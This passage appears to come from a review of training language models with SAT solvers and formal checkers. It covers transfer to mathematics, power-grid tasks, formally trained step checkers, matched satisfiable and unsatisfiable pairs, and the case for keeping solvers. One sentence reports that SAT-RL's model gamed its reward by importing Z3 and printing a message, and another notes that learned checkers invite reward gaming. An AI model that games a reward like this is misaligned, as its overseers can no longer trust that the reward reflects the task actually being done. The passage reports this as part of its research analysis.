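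SATURN did better in all three comparisons, with far fewer problems, although each difference alone is small enough to be noise. The published 8.8% improvement over Logic-RL is a relative figure for the first model, equal to 2.9 points. The DeepScaleR result is the most useful because that model had already been trained with reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics and programming examples. It had probably learned the answer format by then, yet it still gained 2.4 points.

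Liu and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train the 1.5B model on 1,000 hard mathematics problems, which raised the average to 44.9%, compared with 48.2% for SATURN. The two approaches differ in both training method and problems, so these results cannot show that SAT problems are better training material than mathematics.

### Later results on mathematics

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) provides stronger evidence of transfer. A 7B model was trained only on constraint puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and tested on very hard olympiad problems. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Better formatting is a less likely explanation here, since a model that sometimes fails to box its answer will usually box it in at least one of 32 attempts. However, this measure does not show how reliable the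 model became, because a model that tries more varied approaches can solve more problems at least once without being right more often. The gain also combines the effects of both stages of training.

Sun and Meel tested SAT-RL on AIME 2025, but the change in score was too small to show whether training helped or hurt. The model made eight attempts at each of 30 problems. It got 208 of the 240 attempts right before training and 212 after, and it solved 28 problems at least once both times. One problem going from four correct attempts to eight would account for the whole difference. Even if attempts at the same problem vary independently, the standard error of the difference is about five attempts, so the data fit anything from a loss of 6 to a gain of 14. The base model also had little room to improve. It never solved two of the problems, and getting every attempt right on the other 28 would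 have added only 16 correct attempts. The test measures unaided reasoning only if the model could not run code during it.

### A failure on power grids

Training on solved problems can also fail to teach a model to solve others of the same kind. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of electricity grids with 14, 30 or 118 connection points. Without tools, the models had to set the generators' output and the voltages so that power balanced at every point and all equipment stayed within its limits.

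Nearly all the models satisfied between 55% and 60% of the constraints, whatever their size and training. The limits on generators and voltages make up about 60% of the constraints, and the models almost always met them, since any ordinary-looking value satisfies them, whereas balancing the power requires calculation. On the 30-point grid, fine-tuning on correct solutions raised the share of points where Qwen3-8B balanced the power from 0.2% to 4.2%. The model's answers became easier to read and numerically closer to the solver's, but they still violated the power balance equations.

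Reinforcement learning with a reward for satisfied constraints did somewhat better. A distilled 8B Llama model balanced 24.6% of the points on the 30-point grid, up from 10.6%, but its share on the 14-point grid fell from 3.9% to 1.4%. The reward may be part of the problem, because a model earns more than half of the available constraint reward by staying within limits.

The result shows that a model can closely imitate the solver's answers without learning a method that produces them. It does not rule out transfer from SAT to mathematics. The task is harder than a logic puzzle because small rounding errors can break an equation, and the models have at most 32 billion parameters.

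### Training a model to check steps

Solver-checked training might transfer more easily if the model learns to judge reasoning instead of producing it. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, tested this with FoVer, which trains a process reward model (a language model that scores each step of a solution).

Two small models first wrote formal solutions to logic problems and formal proofs about school arithmetic. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the proofs, and Z3 checked the logic steps. As in PROOF-R1, a logic step counted as wrong if it did not follow from the statements it cited, even if it followed from the full set of premises. Kamoi and colleagues collected 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong, and fine-tuned two models to answer "correct" or "incorrect" for each.

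They then tested these checkers on solutions written in ordinary language. In the first test, the score is the probability that a checker ranks a correct step above a wrong one, so random guessing would score 50%. In the other tests, the checker picks one of seven solutions by comparing their weakest steps, and the table shows how often the chosen answer is right.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
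|---|---|---|
| Spotting wrong steps in mathematics | 67.4 → 77.3% | 75.9 → 85.8% |
| Choosing answers: mathematics | 53.0 → 54.7% | 64.8 → 66.2% |
| Choosing answers: logic | 48.9 → 50.6% | 54.2 → 56.6% |
| Choosing answers: whether one sentence implies another | 47.8 → 55.6% | 58.4 → 58.4% |
| Choosing answers: schedules, tracking objects, sorting words | 74.0 → 80.0% | 69.7 → 70.7% |

The checkers became much better at spotting errors, but in mathematics this only slightly improved the choice of answers. Choosing better can help only when the seven solutions include both right and wrong answers.

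Some of the improvement is probably from learning the format, because the untrained models had no practice at giving one-word verdicts. Comparing FoVer with other process reward models helps separate out this effect, because those models had also learned to score steps, mostly from mathematics. In the last row of the table, two other Llama-based models reached 74.0% and 77.2%, compared with 80.0% for FoVer. Formal labels therefore seem to teach something useful beyond the format, at least for Llama. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that checking transfers well because the output is always a one-word verdict, whether the step is a formula or a sentence.

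The formal training also made the checker too strict. In one solution, it marked down a step that rounded 5.444… to 5.44, although the answer had to be a whole number and the rounding didn't change it.

A trained checker may also be risky as a source of rewards. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned checker, even one trained on formally verified labels, brings back the opportunities for gaming that exact checks remove. Exact checks can be gamed too. SAT-RL's model, for example, earned a reward for importing Z3 and printing a message. But a flaw in a learned checker is harder to find than one in a programmed rule, which people can read and fix.

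### Satisfiability or surface features

A model can score well on SAT problems without following the logic. Random formulas with few clauses per variable usually have a solution, and those with many usually do not, so a model can guess well from that ratio alone.

Zhang and colleagues removed this clue in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* by building matched pairs of formulas. Each pair contains an unsatisfiable formula and a copy made satisfiable by one small edit, such as negating a single literal. The two formulas look almost the same, and a model gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" classifies half of the formulas correctly but gets no credit for any pair. A model that guesses at random would get credit for about a quarter of the pairs.

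With 25 variables, GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right. Models that do not reason at length mostly got less than 20%, although their ordinary accuracy was around 50%. They did worse than random guessing because they called nearly every formula satisfiable. With 50 variables, GPT-5 fell to 35%, and only about a fifth of its runs finished. It stayed accurate up to 50 variables on matched pairs of the easier 2-SAT formulas.

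GPT-5 therefore responds to the logic of a formula, but only when the formula is below a certain size. The weaker models' scores may understate their ability, because the prompt required them to output the result with no extra explanation, which may have left them little room to reason. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models can probably handle larger formulas.

Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the formulas as vertex cover problems, which ask whether a limited number of points in a network can touch every connection. With 25 variables, GPT-5's score on pairs fell from 79% to about 27%. Across all models, the answers to the two versions matched 75% of the time. They take this as a sign of stable decision rules, though a model that always answered yes would match 100% of the time.

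The drop could come from the less familiar form or from the greater length, since the standard translation turns 25 variables and 90 clauses into a network of 320 points. The BlocksWorld experiments described earlier better isolate the effect of wording. In those, Qwen3-32B planned correctly for 61% of the ordinary problems but only 10% of those with disguised names. Bernier and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Duchnowski and colleagues, which found that performance on hard combinatorial problems depends strongly on how the text presents them.

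Matched pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems would be a good test for SATURN's models, which were trained only on formulas that have solutions. Peng and colleagues found that training only on solvable problems made a model much worse at recognising unsolvable ones. SATURN's models might have become more inclined to assume that a solution exists, as well as better at finding one.

### Whether to keep the solver

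Even if training improves unaided reasoning, removing the solver may not be wise. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues for keeping it whenever people can state the constraints exactly, checking an answer is easy, and a wrong answer would have serious consequences. Its main argument is that accuracy describes a whole set of answers, while a user needs to know whether a particular answer is right. If a model is right 99.9% of the time, the user still can't tell which answer in a thousand is wrong.

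In this design, a neural network proposes an answer and a program checks it against the constraints. If the check fails, the network can try again with details of the violation, and after a set number of failures a solver takes over. No answer reaches the user unchecked, and the network cannot skip the check or override the result, whereas language models that decide whether to call a tool sometimes do.

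Much of Kong and colleagues' evidence comes from Sudoku. SATNet, a neural network, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it was trained on but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer digits filled in. AKOrN, a newer network, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles after sampling 4,096 answers to each. They also answer the objection that larger models will eventually solve the problem. They point out that GPT-5 solved only 33% of a set of difficult Sudoku variants, and that a solver would be far cheaper even if a model became almost perfect.

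The argument about single answers holds however good models become, but the guarantee covers only the formal constraints. In Sudoku, those are fixed in advance. If a model has to translate the constraints from a text, the program may certify an answer to the wrong problem. Kong and colleagues list wrong translations among the failures of current tool use, but their design cannot detect them. The guarantee also assumes that the solver finishes, but a real solver may return `unknown`.

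Kong and colleagues' evidence about language models is weaker. SATNet and AKOrN are small specialised networks, and the GPT-5 result is more than a year old. They say they would give up their position if a purely neural system broke the constraints in less than 1% of cases on a new kind of test set. Such a result would refute their prediction that violations persist, but by their own reasoning it would not guarantee that any particular answer satisfies the constraints.

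The argument for dropping the solver is that recent models do well without one. In Sun and Meel's tests on SATBench, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna 92.0%, compared with 56.0% for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Formalising a problem also introduces errors, and in the planning experiments strong models often did better when they planned directly.

Accuracy can be much lower than these averages where search matters most. The older o4-mini, for example, did far worse on the largest unsolvable SATBench puzzles than on the whole set. The fairest comparison uses the same model with and without a solver. When Orvalho and colleagues asked for the best solution to scheduling and independent-set problems, GPT-5.5 solved none by answering directly and more than half with a MaxSAT solver. Solvers also search more efficiently. An ordinary SAT solver solved all 1,000 of SATURN's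 harder test problems in 0.14 seconds, while the trained 7B model solved 38% of them per attempt.

The two sides disagree less once the type of answer is clear. If the answer is a seating plan, a short program can check it against the conditions without a solver. If the answer is that no plan exists, or that a given plan is the best possible, substituting values into the formulas can't confirm it. That requires a proof, and a solver is usually the easiest way to get one. In both cases, the formulas still have to match the text of the problem.
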